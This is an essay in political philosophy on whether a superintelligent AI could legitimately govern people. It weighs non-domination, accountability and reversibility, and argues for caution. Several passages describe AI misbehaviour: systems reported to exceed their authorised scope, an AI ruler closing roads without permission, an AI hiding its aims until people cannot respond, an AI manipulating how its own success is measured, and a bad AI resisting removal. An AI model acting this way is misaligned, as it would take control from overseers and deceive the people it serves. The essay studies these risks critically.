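In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. He calls freedom from such power non-domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes every day, but only as long as the master allows it. Pettit later used the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her, but nineteenth-century law would let him stop her whenever he chose, so Pettit doesn't consider her free.

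Pettit thinks a government can interfere with people without dominating them if citizens share control over it equally. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this standard to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in most fields. Even a kind one would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

In 2003, the philosopher Matthew Kramer offered the counterexample of a giant who is strong and clever enough to subdue everyone nearby, but who hates the idea and prefers to live alone in a cave. Kramer thought the giant's neighbours were hardly less free because of him, since he was so unlikely to interfere. A perfectly good AI resembles this giant in some ways. People wouldn't need to flatter it, as slaves have had to flatter even kind masters, because flattery wouldn't work.

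Unlike the giant, who stays in his cave, an AI ruler makes laws that people must obey. Its kindness is also less secure than it seems. Bentham's Bulldog wants its values to improve as it reflects, so it can't guarantee that it will never reach a conclusion its subjects would hate. It might conclude, for example, that wild animals have a better claim than farmers to half the world's fields. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and the AI gets the rest of the universe, but humans would keep their share only as long as the much stronger AI thought they should.

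### Six tests for a superintelligent ruler

Rost examines a more limited arrangement than the one in the essay. His imaginary superintelligence has a defined job, such as monitoring treaty compliance. Human institutions can suspend or replace it, and they must renew its mandate periodically. He also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. He applies six tests, first to existing institutions and then to this AI.

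| Dimension | What people must be able to do | Existing example | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Assess the justification for its power | COMPAS in sentencing | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | See what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, but disputed |
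| Non-domination | Contest and constrain its decisions | European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Keep it to tasks that lower levels of government can't do | EU "yellow card" | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Manage if it breaks down or they switch it off | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

The failure on subsidiarity is the easiest to picture. Suppose the city gives an AI control of its flood gates. The gates work so well that councillors also give it control of river traffic. During a storm the AI closes some roads without permission, and the council approves the closures afterwards because they saved lives. Roads, drains and new houses all affect flooding, so before long nobody can say where the AI's job ends, even though elected councillors agreed to nearly every step.

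Formal limits may not prevent this. In the European Union, national parliaments holding a third of the votes can show a "yellow card" if they think a proposed law should be left to member states. The Commission must then review the proposal, but can still go ahead with it. Twelve parliaments showed the first yellow card in 2012, over a proposal on strikes and other collective action. The Commission rejected their objection but withdrew the proposal, saying that it lacked support among governments.

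Rost thinks several AIs checking one another might solve the problem of depending on a single system, and that courts could enforce limits on an AI's role. He is less hopeful about legitimacy and non-domination. Better tools may remove some of the opacity, but he expects a superintelligence to reason in ways no human could follow even with full access to its workings. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because both have the same kind of mind. He argues that theorists of legitimacy have always tacitly assumed this "cognitive comparability" between rulers and ruled. Rawls assumed that citizens could follow the reasons given to them, Pettit that they could recognise arbitrary power, and Raz that they could judge an authority's record.

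If the assumption fails, several safeguards fail with it. In a human government, one check can catch an abuse that another misses. But if every check depends on understanding the same AI, one misunderstanding could defeat them all, much as one bad answer could mislead all 20 towns that relied on the same model.

Rost overstates how universal the assumption has been. Parents govern small children, and courts appoint guardians for adults with severe dementia. But those guardians answer to other adults who understand them, while a superintelligence might have nobody comparable to answer to except another AI. Rulers have also claimed superior minds they didn't have. Mill, who worked for the East India Company when it ruled much of India, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism was legitimate over "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement. Subjects therefore have good reason to want someone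 other than the ruler to test such claims.

People can sometimes judge a result without understanding the method behind it. An amateur who can't follow a chess program's strategy can still see that it has won. Rost accepts this and suggests restricting advanced AI to areas where people can assess outcomes. Decisions about flood gates would meet that condition more easily than theories about population would.

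Rost also considers the complaint that he rigged his tests by taking them from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, so the tests don't fail everything. An instrumentalist could still reject the tests that demand more than good results. Rost's better answer is that anyone who cares only about results needs an independent way to detect bad ones. A superintelligence could anticipate how people would measure its success and influence the measurements, and it might be the only one able to tell whether they were measuring the right thing.

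### Could people take the power back?

Misjudging an AI ruler would matter less if people could take power back from it. The Romans had a similar safeguard for dictators, who received sweeping powers in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The limit worked while dictators depended on people who expected them to leave, but four centuries later Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Julius Caesar then took it for life.

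Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handover to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. But he doesn't see why leaving power with humans, who may later pass it to AI, is less risky than giving it to an AI that may later pass it back. After all, humans have kept harmful institutions for centuries.

An example with invented numbers shows why waiting may be less risky. Suppose human rule is worth 40, rule by a good AI 100 and rule by a bad one 0, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the AI is good. A permanent handover is then worth 80 on average. If people could always remove a bad AI at once, the average would rise to 88, because they would return to 40 in the bad cases. But bad AIs are the most likely to resist removal, and if people could remove one only a quarter of the time, the average would be 82. Now suppose people kept power for another ten years,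 which lowered the value of every outcome by 3 points, and learned from further tests which kind of AI they had. They would get 97 in the good cases and 37 in the bad, an average of 85. In this example, waiting is better than a handover that people can't reliably reverse, though it wouldn't be if the tests revealed little or the delay were very dangerous.

To use a legal right to take power back, people would also need to know how to run hospitals, courts and power stations. After leaving these to machines for decades, they might have lost the skills and the confidence.

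The notes to the Forethought interview mention the opposite possibility, that we should "tie ourselves to the mast". Odysseus had his crew bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People might similarly want to stop themselves from dismissing a wise AI in a panic, or because it was protecting a minority they wanted to exploit. Constitutions already make some rights hard to repeal for similar reasons. But Odysseus's crew untied him once they had passed the island, whereas nobody would have the power to reverse a permanent handover.

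### Misjudging the ruler

In 2026 developers reported that leading AI systems did not reliably stay within the scope that people had authorised. This weakens the claim that AIs are already more virtuous than people, since a friendly manner in conversation is poor evidence of how a system will behave when it works alone on a long task. It doesn't show that the systems were secretly hostile, and it tells us little about what better training could achieve. But an AI ruler would need to stay reliably within its authorised scope, because limits on its role would be useless if it didn't keep to them.

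Good behaviour in small matters may not carry over to large ones. An AI that runs a company honestly for ten years has never had the chance to take over a country. If it had hidden aims, it would have good reason to wait, and the first test of its loyalty would come after people had given up the power to respond. Research into its internal workings could help by providing evidence beyond its conduct.

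A reader's comment on Forethought's site points out that the AI must be aligned with human values but also willing to reject them if they turn out to be wrong. These requirements needn't contradict each other, since people might sincerely want the AI to find out what is right and do it. But people would struggle to tell a moral discovery from a malfunction. If the AI announced that they must give up half their farmland to wild animals, it might have seen something humans had missed, or its training might have gone wrong. People would have to judge its arguments, even though they handed over the decision because they judge such questions badly.

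Bentham's Bulldog would first check that the AI was good at philosophy, for example by surveying professional philosophers, and then ask it about the largest decisions. The philosophers could reliably recognise ability up to about their own level. The interview with Moorhouse covered the idea of training AIs to reason from different starting principles and seeing whether they reach the same conclusions. Agreement between such AIs would be better evidence than agreement between near-copies, but the AIs could still share a mistake inherited from the human writing they all learned from.

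He accepts that nobody should hand over power until they are confident about alignment, unless the alternative is worse. Yet he also thinks his argument counts against making it harder for AI to make governmental decisions, because such restrictions reduce the chance that a handover ever happens. This is an odd conclusion while his own conditions remain unmet. If a legislature can repeal the restrictions once an AI has passed the tests, keeping them until then does relatively little harm.

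### Losing control without deciding to

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without ever deciding to hand over power, even if no AI plotted to seize control. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less visibly, because these systems need human labour and thought to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies have to please people who have money to spend, and most people have it because they work.

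If AI did nearly all the work better and more cheaply, this dependence would weaken. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. Young people would have less reason to spend years learning skills that a machine was about to acquire, so human ability would decline even before the machine arrived. A strike wouldn't hurt an employer who didn't need the strikers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, and the companies could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

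In the milder version, people stay rich in absolute terms while a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the worse version, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each AI with its designer's intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the pressure comes from competition between the companies and governments that use AI. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

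Countries that live on oil give some idea of what happens when a state doesn't need its people's taxes, although they still need human soldiers and officials. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison supports the worry only weakly, and suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

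Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as people resisting the loss of their power. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička also expects people to react to what they think AI is going to do, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Serious conflict could therefore break out before the technology arrives, and the change might be far from gradual.

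Some people are already resisting. By Rost's account, more than 133,000 people have signed a call for international action to prevent uncontrolled development of superintelligence, and the House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026. British students also got exam grades set by an algorithm withdrawn within days. Jedlička argues persuasively that the outcome isn't inevitable. But resistance works partly because employers and governments need the people who are resisting, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that this need will disappear. If both are right, people have the best chance of setting limits early, while their work is still needed.

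This also creates a problem for Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks a good handover might happen gradually. He expects there would still be distinct moments when people could check his conditions, such as a decision to give AIs control of the legal system. But judges who sign whatever an AI drafts have already given it much of that control without any vote.

### The risks of human rule

He could answer that these dangers have to be compared with those of leaving humans in charge, which are also severe. Human governments have fought world wars, run slave empires and built enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly signalled an American missile attack, and the world was lucky that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has a 1 in 6 chance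 of suffering an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of its potential.

Both examples also give reasons for caution about AI rule. Petrov was a human who refused to believe a machine. Ord estimates that unaligned AI is the largest single danger, at 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The risks of human rule are therefore a strong argument for governing better, but a weak one for quickly giving power to an AI that people don't yet know how to check.

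It would also be fairer to compare AI rule with rule by humans who take AI advice. Bentham's Bulldog rejects this mixed arrangement because human vetoes would make good decisions worse, just as an amateur's vetoes would make Magnus Carlsen play worse chess. But politics differs from chess in that people disagree about its goals and bad decisions can kill. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and people veto 8 of the wrong ones and 50 of the right ones. The vetoes cause many more errors than they prevent, but they are still worthwhile if the average bad decision would do more than about six times (50/8) as much harm as blocking a good one. Bad decisions that can't be undone could easily be that harmful.

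He also argues that advice wouldn't be enough because people would ignore the advice that mattered most. They already ignore arguments about wild animals, and he expects they would continue to even if a superintelligence agreed with those arguments. He may be right, but then it is unclear why the same people would freely appoint a ruler they expected to act on those arguments. He compares appointing an AI ruler to leaving the world to the next generation, whose values will also differ from ours. But we bring up the next generation ourselves, and we have no choice about leaving them the world because we die. If people accepted an AI ruler without realising what it would do, they wouldn't have meaningfully authorised its decisions, and if they did realise and still agreed, they would probably have been willing to take its advice.
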